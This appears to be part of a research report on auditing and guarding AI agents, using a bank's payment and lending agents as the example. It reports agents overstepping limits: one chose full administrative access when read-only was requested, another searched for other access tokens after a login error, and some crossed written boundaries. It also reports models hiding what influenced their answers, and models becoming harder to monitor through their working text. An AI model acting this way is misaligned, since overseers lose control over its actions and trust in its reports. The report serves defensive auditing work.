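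Dapr has offered signing of workflow histories since version 1.18, released on 10 June 2026 (Dapr, 2026). *Workflow history signing* describes it as a preview feature that is off by default. After each step, Dapr hashes the new events, combines the hash with that of the previous signature, signs the result and saves everything in a single transaction. It checks the entire chain of signatures each time it loads the workflow. If it finds that a running workflow's history has been altered, it stops the workflow and keeps the altered history for inspection.

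Signatures can also become impossible to verify. Dapr's default root certificate, on which all the signatures depend, is valid for one year. If the bank replaces it with one based on a new key, it can no longer verify older histories, even though it may have to keep them for several years. Dapr recommends renewing certificates with the same root key.

### Why an unaltered record can still be false

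A hash chain shows that nobody changed a record after the software wrote it, but not that the record was complete or true when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent. They then made aider's harness, the code that runs the agent, write false records. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

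Such gaps also occur by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found that tool calls were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Of 365 unaltered records from five agents, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

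Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal whether a record has been altered. In a test using 115 records, each altered in one place, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered versions, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered versions and 10% of the originals.

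A second log that the harness could not change exposed most alterations. A separate process recorded all messages between the harness and the model, along with the programs the agent ran and the files it changed. Software then checked each log against the other. Using rules fixed before the runs, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

The second log needs to cover actions as well as messages. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before the model saw the result, so the message log also showed a pass. The log of programs still contained the test's original exit code, which revealed the change in all 11 runs where the test had failed.

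These were coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and nobody has run the same test on a bank's agents. A bank could still copy the approach by sending all model traffic through a gateway run by a different team and comparing the agent's trace with the payment system's records. Ren and colleagues illustrate the value of outside records with a trading agent whose books list 3,000 shares while the broker's statement lists 2,800.

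Anyone who controls both logs could alter both, so Dai and colleagues also retrieved the model provider's stored copies of 708 model calls. All 708 matched their second log exactly. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined had such an independent check. Thirteen kept no audit log of this kind, and the other three kept one that only the framework wrote.

The model's own account of its work is an even weaker record, because it may report a sanctions check that never ran. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software that executes the tools should sign a receipt for each call, recording the time, the number of results, and hashes of the input and output. If the model reports five results and the receipt lists three, the bank can detect the mismatch. If the check never ran, there is no receipt. This protects the bank against false statements by the model, but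 not against faults in the software that signs the receipts.

### Summaries and missing links

In long runs, the text can become too long for the model, so the software replaces the older part with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that this can lose constraints and identifiers. Suppose the agent's notes on the £48,000 payment contain "no match for Norvale Trading, legal name not checked", and the summary shortens this to "sanctions clear". The bank needs to keep both the original and the summary, and record when the replacement happened. An auditor can't tell from the summary alone that the check was incomplete, and one who sees only the original may wrongly assume that the model still had the note about the legal name when it made its recommendation.

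When several agents share a task, the bank also needs links between their traces. If one agent gathers facts about the customer and another recommends an action, complete traces of both don't prove that the second agent used the first one's output. Ren and colleagues propose labelled links such as "derived from", "uses context" and "delegates to". Each link would also record whether the system observed it, an agent declared it or someone inferred it later.

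Dapr can attach a signed statement to a result that one service returns to another. The statement identifies the request and contains a hash of the input and output, so the receiving service can reject a result that belongs to a different request. According to InfoQ (2026), Dapr can also pass along the history of earlier steps, so later services can trace where a request came from.

These links are harder to maintain between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can control all the agents in its own system, but loses that control once other organisations' agents take part. If a supplier's agent checks the beneficiary for the bank, the bank must agree with the supplier on shared identifiers and access to the supplier's records. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) lists verifiable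 logs with many writers among the problems that still need technical work.

### What published trading agents record

None of the studies of trading agents that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded all five elements needed to reconstruct a decision. The closest studies recorded three. Alpha Arena was a contest in which models traded cryptocurrency with real money, and NextFund tracks the performance of agents that manage portfolios. FinAbstain lets an agent decline to make a forecast when the evidence is thin. Authority-Inference Separation is a design in which ordinary software checks that each trade is authorised before it can go ahead.

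| Element | Alpha Arena | NextFund | FinAbstain | Authority-Inference Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent's stated reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Link from order to its intent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Model version and configuration | No | No | No | Policy version |
| Human intervention | No | No | Referrals to a person | Approvals |

The surveyed studies most often recorded stated reasoning and time-stamped inputs. Few recorded human intervention or the link between an order and its intent, and many did not record individual decisions.

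These results are provisional because one person classified the studies, often from summaries. They also cover only published research, and a trading firm may log more than researchers report. Still, they suggest that a bank that copies a published design will have to add much of the audit trail itself.

### Keeping enough without keeping too much

A trace complete enough for an auditor also contains a lot of personal data. The sample record includes a customer's profile and the name of someone they paid, and OpenTelemetry warns that even the text of a search may be sensitive. This makes it harder to satisfy both the retention rules and the GDPR's storage limit described earlier.

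Passwords and access keys are the easiest to handle, because an auditor never needs them. The software should remove them before it writes the event and record only which account the agent used. If a key gets into write-once storage, the bank can't delete it early, so it should cancel the key instead.

Personal data is harder to handle because deleting an event breaks the hash chain. The bank can avoid this by keeping the content in a separate store and putting only its hash in the chain, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the content and the chain remains valid. An auditor can still confirm that the agent checked a customer's profile at 10:02:16, but not what the profile contained.

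A plain hash may still reveal short pieces of data. British account numbers have eight digits, so a computer can quickly hash all 100 million possibilities and find the one that matches. To prevent this, the bank can add a long random value to each item before hashing it, and delete that value along with the content.

If the content itself is in write-once storage or old backups, the bank can encrypt each case with its own key and destroy the key when the retention period ends. It should first check whether its data protection authority accepts this as deletion.

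The bank also has to keep track of copies of a trace, which may exist in the engineers' monitoring tool, at a software supplier and in the set of old alerts that the bank uses for repeated runs. The engineers may need their copy for only a few weeks. That set of alerts may be useful for years, so the bank should replace the real customers in it with invented ones.

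## Explaining why the agent decided as it did

Even a complete trace may not explain why the payment-alert agent chose "investigate" over "escalate". To explain the choice, the bank can use the reasons the model wrote, the data and rules on record, or tests in which it changes one fact and runs the agent again.

| Explanation | What a regulator can learn from it | What a customer can learn from it | What it leaves open |
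|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | What the model gave as its reasons | Little, until the bank has checked them | Whether those reasons produced the decision |
| Data and rules on record | Which data the agent received, which policy applied, and whether the agent's statements match the data | Which of their data the agent had, so that they can correct mistakes | How much each fact counted |
| Tests with a changed fact | How often the decision changes without the fact, with a margin of error | Whether different data would probably have changed the result | Why the original run ended as it did |

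Ren and colleagues rank evidence about trading agents as an auditor would. From lowest to highest, their ranking is the agent's own reasoning and stated confidence, internal records, reruns and stress tests, inspection of the model's internals, and outside confirmation, such as a broker's statement. Outside confirmation can prove that a trade or payment happened, but it rarely helps explain why an agent proposed it.

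### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

In 2025, Anthropic researchers put hints into multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that followed a hint mentioned it in their working text, or chain of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The texts that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed account isn't necessarily more faithful.

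Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Each model answered the questions without hints, then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their working text acknowledged the hint in 70% of those cases. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% between models and was not clearly higher for larger ones.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, 54% of those citing a Stanford professor's opinion and 36% of those citing the model's own earlier answer. A bank's files often contain material like the last two kinds of hint, such as a relationship manager's comment or the agent's previous recommendation on the same customer.

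The percentages are not very precise. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some models may have switched answers through ordinary variation between runs. Those models were right not to mention the hint.

The final answers gave much less complete reasons than the working texts. In a rough keyword search, Young found that about 87.5% of the working texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A bank that keeps only the answer, with its short statement of reasons, therefore keeps the less informative record.

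Written reasons can also leave out a factor that lenders may not legally use. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of synthetic loan applications that differed in one detail. When that detail was a sentence about the applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often across 2,500 applications. When its decision changed, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

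In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern when it refused the loan and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when it approved the loan. Each explanation was plausible on its own, so an auditor who read only one of the two files would have found nothing wrong. The size of the effect may differ in newer models.

### Why working text may become less useful

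Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out the steps, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A routine payment alert may need less reasoning than such problems, so the step that decided it might never appear in the model's written reasoning.

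AISI also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, so the test doesn't show how often they leave things out in ordinary use. In the technical report on AISI's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties are weakening faster than they expected.

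In March 2026, OpenAI tested leading models on more than 13,000 tasks with instructions such as avoiding certain words, and found that they had little control over their working text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked common ways of improving models to both this control and the ability to reason without written steps. Models reason better without written steps if their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on text from other models can give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their working text.

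The working text can still help the bank decide what to test. If it mentions a relationship manager's comment, the bank can remove that comment from the input and run the agent again. But a comment may have affected the decision even if the text doesn't mention it.

Customers of hosted services may not receive any of the model's reasoning text. Recent Claude models omit it by default. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI returned only a summary and the number of reasoning tokens.

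A summary can be misleading even if every sentence in it is true. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, point out that a summary may leave out hedges, changes of mind and corrections, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Suppose the working text on the £48,000 payment went back and forth between "investigate" and "escalate" four times. If the summary contains only the arguments for "investigate", an auditor won't know that the decision was close.

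The bank also cannot solve the problem by asking the agent for its reasons later. The model would write a new text based on whatever the bank showed it, without access to the calculations behind the original decision. The Decoder reports that when AISI asked models about rules they had broken in cybersecurity tests, the models described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of cases.

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone who relies on working text should list what they have tested and what they only assume. In their example, a university wants to know whether a tutoring assistant gives in to misleading claims of authority. The assistant's working text mentioned the claim in 73% of cases, but seven tests of the model's internals did not find a specific part through which the claim affected the answer. In all 22 test cases, a second model correctly identified whether the claim had changed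 the answer, but a simple check of the final answer did equally well.

On this evidence, Li and colleagues would let the university use the second model to flag similar answers, but not use the working text to explain to students how the assistant reached its answer. By the same standard, a bank shouldn't send a refused applicant the lending agent's working text as the explanation.

One useful test checks whether the answer depends on the working text at all. Young describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut the text short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. The results varied substantially between tasks, so a bank would have to test its own tasks. It would normally need to run the model itself, because it has to edit the text before the model continues.

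### Checking the agent's statements against the record

It is easier to check whether the agent's statements are true. Khatchadourian proposes to measure evidence support, which is the share of checkable claims in an output that the retained evidence bears out:

F = S / C,

where C is the number of checkable claims and S the number that the evidence supports.

Suppose the agent gave these reasons for its recommendation on the £48,000 payment: "The customer has never paid Norvale Trading before. Norvale Trading is not on the sanctions list. At £48,000, the payment is above the customer's review limit of £50,000. The risk score is 54, which is medium."

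| Claim | Retained evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier payment to Norvale Trading | Customer profile with all past payments, none of them to this company | Supported |
| Norvale Trading is not on the sanctions list | No match for the trading name; the agent did not search for the legal name | Unresolved |
| The payment is above the review limit | Payment of £48,000, limit of £50,000 | Contradicted |
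| The risk score is 54, medium | Risk score of 54, medium | Supported |

The evidence supports two of the four claims, so F is 50%. A program that only matched names and numbers would have found all of them in the trace and scored the statement 100%. To judge the claim about the limit, the program has to compare the two amounts and, as Khatchadourian notes, check that they are in the same units and apply to the same time. A claim can also be supported without sharing any words with the record. For example, "this is a new payee" means the same as the first claim.

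The bank should decide in advance how to split a text into claims, how much rounding to allow and when several records together support a claim. It should also report contradicted claims separately from unresolved ones, because a false statement is usually more serious than one nobody can confirm. If an output contains no checkable claims, the bank should report that instead of a score of 100%.

Khatchadourian offers the formula as a target and has not validated any software that calculates it. A bank could ask another model to do the grading, but that model may miss errors. Li and colleagues gave a panel of three OpenAI models the correct answers and asked it to judge analyses of security flaws in code. The panel marked only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect and rated most of the others partly or fully correct. Newer models may do better, but a bank should compare a grader's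 verdicts with those of its own staff before relying on it.

An explanation can have high evidence support and still be unfaithful. In Arcuschin and colleagues' pair of loan applications, the model cited the same true debt ratio to justify opposite decisions. The measure also doesn't count omissions, so an agent that found a sanctions match, left it out of its explanation and reported three harmless facts would score 100%.

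The bank can avoid some of these problems by writing the account from the records instead of from the model's text. Ren and colleagues recommend that every statement in such an account cite the record behind it. For the payment alert, one sentence might read, "At 10:02:15 the agent searched the list of 3 December for 'Norvale Trading' and found no match (event 3)." A regulator can learn from this what information the agent had, but not which part of it mattered most.

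### Changing a fact and running the agent again

In a counterfactual test, the bank changes a fact to find out whether it mattered to the decision. If the agent's decisions vary when the same case is repeated, the bank compares the refusal rate under the original fact with the rate under the changed one.

Suppose the lending agent refuses an applicant who has missed several loan payments. The bank runs the application 100 times as submitted and 100 times without the missed payments. The agent recommends refusal in 60 of the first 100 runs and 20 of the others, a difference of 40 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

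√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs. Here it is about 6.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28 to 52 points. The bank can therefore say with some confidence that the missed payments made refusal much more likely.

At the same rates, ten runs of each version would give six refusals for one version and two for the other. Even if the missed payments had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples.

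The test also shows that the agent would have approved the original application in about 40% of runs. No fact about the applicant explains why the run the bank acted on produced a refusal rather than an approval. The missed payments are still a reason for the refusal, but chance also contributed. A bank that finds this should reconsider relying on a single run for such applications.

For a fair comparison, the bank should keep the model version, prompts and settings of the original decision. It should also do the following:

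- Alternate between the two versions of the application, so that a busy server or an unannounced update affects both equally.
- Change the fact everywhere it appears, including in the stored tool results.
- Add a third version with an irrelevant change, such as a different phone number, to check that editing the file doesn't affect the result by itself.

Changing only one fact can be hard. Missed payments, for example, also lower an applicant's credit score. If the bank deletes the missed payments but leaves the score alone, the file is inconsistent and the agent may react to the inconsistency. If the bank also raises the score, it measures the combined effect of the two changes. Either test can be useful, but the bank has to record which one it ran.

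A fact can also matter even if removing it changes nothing. In this invented example, the applicant has both missed payments and high debts:

| Application | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 95% |
| Without the missed payments | 93% |
| With lower debts | 92% |
| Without the missed payments and with lower debts | 15% |

Either problem alone is enough for a refusal, so a bank that tested them by removing one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The applicant also needs to know about both, because paying off the debts would still leave the other reason for refusal.

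Arcuschin and colleagues ran many pairs of applications to test whether the agent treats a whole group of customers differently, which tests on one application can't show. They used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions. If the differences were due to chance, about as many decisions should change in one direction as in the other.

Suppose the bank submits each of 2,500 applications twice, with and without a sentence showing that English isn't the applicant's first language, and 200 pairs get different decisions. In 120 of those pairs, the agent approves only the version without the sentence, and in 80 it approves only the version with it. The test statistic is (120 − 80)² / (120 + 80) = 8. If the sentence had no effect, a value at least that high would occur in about 0.5% of tests.

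That result looks convincing if the bank tested only this sentence. If it tested 20 factors, some would probably look important by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of factors. With 20 factors, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the result is no longer significant. The bank could collect more applications before drawing a conclusion.

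A similar problem arises if the bank tests many applications and reports only the largest differences, because some will be large by chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for cases where noise hides the effect of a change. It uses cross-fitting, which generally means choosing cases with one part of the data and measuring them with another. The bank could choose applications based on their first 50 runs and report the difference measured in the next 50 only.

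### Letting the model extract facts and fixed rules decide

The bank can avoid many of these reruns if the model only reads the documents and fills in a form, and ordinary software makes the decision by applying fixed rules to the form. Young describes a research version of this design, Faithful CoT by Lyu and colleagues, in which a model translates a question into a program and other software runs it.

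Suppose the bank refuses any loan that would bring an applicant's monthly debt payments above 40% of income. The model reads the applicant's documents and enters an income of £2,900 and debt payments of £1,340. The software calculates 46% and refuses the loan. The bank can explain this step exactly without repeated runs, and can also tell the applicant that an income of at least £3,350 with the same debts would have changed the result.

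But the form may be wrong. If the model overlooked £600 a month from a second job, the true ratio is 38% and the bank should have approved the loan. The explanation would accurately describe how the software reached its decision, but it would be based on the wrong income.

The bank therefore has to test the extraction separately. It can have staff fill in the same form for a sample of applications and compare the results field by field. If a form has eight fields and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 8% of forms will contain at least one mistake. A mistake is more likely to change the decision when the application is close to a limit, so the bank should pay most attention to those applications.

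If the model also records the page and passage where it found each value, an employee can check the income against the payslip in seconds. The bank can also show applicants the values and let them correct mistakes before it decides. Applicants are more likely to notice that a second job is missing than to find a flaw in the agent's reasoning.

The choice of fields matters as much as their accuracy. A field such as "monthly income" can be read from the documents, but "stability of employment: low, medium or high" requires a judgement. If the rules refuse everyone rated "low", the model in effect makes the decision when it fills in that field, and the bank must again explain why the model chose that rating. The bank could replace the field with facts, such as the number of employers in the past three years, and put the judgement into a rule that people can read and challenge.

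Young notes that Faithful CoT doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that can't be translated into a program. For the payment-alert agent, a rule could escalate every sanctions match, but the bank would struggle to write a rule for judging whether a customer's explanation of an unusual payment is believable. The bank could use rules where they work and leave the remaining alerts to the model or an analyst. The trace should then show whether a rule, the model or an analyst decided each alert, because the bank can give an exact reason only for the alerts that rules decided.

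## Limiting what the agent can do with automatic checks

The bank can explain a wrongly released payment only after the money has gone. To stop the payment beforehand, it needs guardrails, which are automatic checks that allow, block or change an agent's input, output or action. Suppose the bank now lets the payment-alert agent release or hold payments instead of only recommending what to do. The agent's request to release the £48,000 could meet six kinds of guardrail, in this order:

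| Guardrail | What it guarantees | What it can't detect | What it leaves in the audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow credentials | The agent's account can't do anything outside its permissions | A permitted action that is wrong in this case | The account, its permissions and any refusal |
| Output schema | The tool call has the right fields and types | False values, or an action that policy forbids | The schema version and any rejected output |
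| Policy rules on tool calls | No call that breaks one of the rules goes through | Anything that no rule covers, or facts the rule doesn't look up | The rule, the facts it used and the verdict |
| Spending and rate limits | The total stays under a cap | Wrong payments below the cap | The limit and the running total at that moment |
| Sandbox | Code can't reach files or networks outside a set boundary | Harm inside the boundary | Attempts to cross the boundary |
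| Classifier | Nothing for certain, only a measured error rate | Anything missing from its input | The verdict, the stated reason and the model version |

The guarantees hold only if the software works as designed and the agent has no other route to the payment system.

### Credentials and schemas

A credential is a key or account that the agent uses to identify itself to another system. The payment-alert agent needs to read customer profiles and the sanctions list, and to release or hold the payment it is handling. It doesn't need to create payments or change a beneficiary's account number. If its credential doesn't permit those actions, the payment system refuses any request for them, whatever the model has written.

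Agents can choose permissions that are too broad when they set up access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where someone at the company asked the coding agent Claude Code for read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another agent that hit a login error and began searching for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. Limiting an account's permissions therefore helps little if the agent can also read files that contain more powerful keys.

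A schema lists the fields a tool call must contain and their types, such as a payment number and either "release" or "hold". Software can reject output that doesn't match the schema, or prevent the model from generating it by restricting which tokens it can choose. But a tool call that matches the schema can still request an action that isn't allowed. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran GPT-4o mini on airline tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 78% of the failures, no tool returned an error but the database ended up wrong, for example because the agent had cancelled a booking against the airline's policy.

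A badly formatted answer can also be mistaken for a refusal. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models review proposed operations, and blocked any operation if the model's answer was unusable. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-9B stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them were stopped only because software couldn't read its answer. It let through 10 of the 80 permitted operations. When its answers had to follow a schema, it still stopped all the forbidden operations and let through 71 of the permitted ones. The bank's audit trail should record "no usable answer" separately from "refused".

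### Policy rules on tool calls

A policy gate checks each tool call against fixed rules before the call runs. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) describe one in *NOMOS*. Each rule has an identifier, the tools it covers, a condition and the sentence of the written policy that it enforces. Rules come in two types:

- A prohibition blocks the call while its condition holds, such as "the sanctions check found a match".
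- A precondition blocks the call until its condition holds, such as "a sanctions check on the legal name found no match".

The choice between a prohibition and a precondition matters when a fact is missing. If the agent never runs the sanctions check, there is no match on record, so the prohibition lets the payment through, while the precondition blocks it. The precondition would also have blocked the £48,000 payment, because the agent searched only for the trading name.

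The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages. If the agent writes that the customer has approved a payment, the gate ignores the claim. When the gate blocks a call, it returns the rule and the policy sentence to the agent, which can then try to meet the condition. If the bank saves the facts and the version of the rules, an auditor can run the rule again years later and get the same verdict without a language model. The bank can also quote the policy sentence to an examiner.

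Two groups have measured how such gates affect an agent's work. In the table, a violation is an action that changed data and broke a separate, hand-written set of rules.

| Tasks and model | Violations without gate | Violations with gate | Task success without gate | Task success with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemma 4 26B (Yu and colleagues) | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
| Retail, Gemma 4 26B (Yu and colleagues) | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
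| Airline, GPT-4o mini (Reddy and colleagues) | – | – | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.2 (Reddy and colleagues) | – | – | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking forbidden changes can raise the success rate. A forbidden change leaves the database wrong, which counts as a failure, but a blocked agent can still look for a permitted solution. With Gemma, both changes in average success could be due to chance. The share of airline tasks on which it would succeed four times in a row rose from 21.2% to 34.4%, which is less likely to be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues repeated the GPT-4o mini test with three times as many runs and got almost the same gain, but they haven't repeated the GPT-5.2 test.

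The fall in violations partly reflects how strictly the researchers read the policy. Many of the airline violations were second changes made after a customer had said yes only once. If one "yes" covers a whole list of changes, the violation rate without the gate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%. With the gate in place, the agent also made fewer changes on the airline tasks (116 instead of 353), but nearly as many as before on the retail tasks.

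An automatic check adds little if the agent's tools already enforce the policy. In a small retail test by Reddy and colleagues where the tools already did this, the success rate was 62.5% without the check and 57.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gates can also block legitimate work. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on banking tasks from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The gate refused the call in all 183 tests where the agent tried to use the attacker's account number or password, though a few unwanted payments to other recipients still went through. Without an attack, the agent's success rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8% when the gate was added, but with only 16 tasks the drop could be chance. The gate refused one payment for a genuine bill whose account number appeared only in the bill.

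### Mistakes in the rules

A fixed rule can be wrong, and it will then repeat the same mistake every time. One of Reddy and colleagues' gates blocked 161 cancellations, all correctly. Another, for baggage charges, blocked 42 calls, and only two of those blocks were correct.

Rules that a language model drafts from a policy need particular care. In Yu and colleagues' tests, the model turned an instruction to authenticate the user before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Simple automatic checks repaired or rejected 37% of the draft airline rules and 13% of the retail ones. In a separate test without these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

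Those checks can't determine whether a workable rule is correct, so Yu and colleagues also tested the rules on recorded conversations. One rule for a telephone company would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully, because the model had reversed the rule's meaning. The bank can likewise test a new rule on its saved traces before switching it on.

It also has to check which parts of the policy have no rule. Yu and colleagues' software drew rules from only eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy, and 21 of the 40 remaining violations fell under two clauses that no rule covered.

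Some policies depend on facts that neither the agent nor the gate has. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes an assistant that shares an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in the folder is for HR and managers only, but the file list doesn't show this. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, went ahead in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. A check with access to the company's data about its people and documents judged 93.0% of all runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for one that used only content. Similarly, a rule about a beneficiary's legal name works only if the gate can look up that name.

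Many agents get the company's rules only as text in their instructions. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes tests in which coding agents had a file of written rules. Some also had an enforced gate, which denied requests in five of 90 steps. In 60 runs with neutral instructions and no gate, agents crossed a boundary four times. Such events are uncommon, but a written rule alone can't prevent them. The gate denied one agent's forbidden request seven times. It logged the attempts, but the service behind it did not, because the request never arrived. The bank therefore has to keep the gate's log as well as the payment system's.

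### Limits and sandboxes

A rule that checks each payment separately can't stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but a daily limit can cap the total. With a limit of £200,000, four wrong payments of £48,000 would go through and the fifth would be blocked. A rate limit, such as 30 releases an hour, caps the number of actions in the same way. The software should reserve each amount before it sends the payment, so that two simultaneous runs can't both use the last £48,000 of the daily limit.

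Retries need a further safeguard. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes a retried request afresh, possibly in different words, so a duplicate check based on the original request may miss it. The bank's code should therefore build the payment reference from the alert number, which stays the same.

A limit also doesn't undo what the agent has already done. A problem was flagged in 31% of Wang and colleagues' 95 failed runs, but no response removed the error already introduced. The bank needs its own procedure for recalling the four payments.

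A sandbox is an isolated environment for the agent's code. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot access the network. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.

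The payment-alert agent could safely analyse a customer's spreadsheet in a sandbox. To release a payment, it has to reach a system outside the sandbox, so the bank has to make an exception and check that request another way. OpenAI recommends making exceptions for precise commands, because a broad exception can remove the boundary altogether. According to Anthropic, sandboxes also take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability.

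### Checks that use a model

A classifier sorts its input into categories, here "allow" and "block". A classifier based on a language model can decide questions that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether an employee's vague request covers what the agent is about to do. But it makes mistakes, and its result can change when someone repeats the check.

Jing and colleagues measured both problems. They wrote 50 scenarios, each placing one operation in four contexts, two where it is permitted and two where it is forbidden. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has delegated authority and forbidden once a manager has withdrawn it. Qwen3Guard, which is designed to detect harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations in the test set, because the wording of an unauthorised refund is not harmful.

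Qwen3.5-9B reviewed the same 160 cases three times at temperature 0.7, with a different seed each time. Across the three runs, it allowed 3, 0 and 14 of the 80 forbidden operations, and 57, 41 and 71 of the 80 permitted ones. A bank using it as a guardrail could not tell an examiner that the same request would always get the same verdict.

Larger models can do much better. On 1,215 requests judged under formal access policies, Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. The correct answers came from policy engines, which apply such rules mechanically. The engines reproduced every verdict, which shows that their verdicts are repeatable but not that the policies were sensible.

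A second model doesn't necessarily help. When Jing and colleagues added OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B, it removed the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests. If two checks each miss 17% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, both will miss about 3%. If they tend to miss the same actions, the combined miss rate is higher. In either case, the second check adds false alarms.

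Model-based checks are a poor choice for questions that can be answered from the records. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had a model judge whether a flight-booking agent had broken four policies. Its verdict matched that of two human annotators, who were among the researchers, in only 39.6% of 208 cases. It was wrong every time it reported that the agent had skipped a required confirmation. Software can check for a skipped confirmation directly by comparing the order of messages and tool calls.

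On the airline tasks, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in task success between their gate and a strong model that read the whole conversation before each change. The model took longer, averaging 37 seconds per conversation compared with 21 for the gate.

For the audit trail, the bank should save the classifier's full input, output and version. The classifier's stated reason for its output, like the agent's, may not be the real one.

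### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for one such guardrail. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command and file change. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier handles most of these approvals. *Auto mode for Claude Code* described it as a research preview and still recommended using it in isolated environments.

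An action can take one of three routes:

1. Tools that only read, and actions that the user's own narrow rules allow, go ahead without the classifier.
2. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
3. Everything else, including most commands and any use of outside services, goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

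The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own text or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't influence its decisions with a plausible justification, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach it. But the classifier can't determine where some values came from. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent looked up from one it invented. A separate check scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

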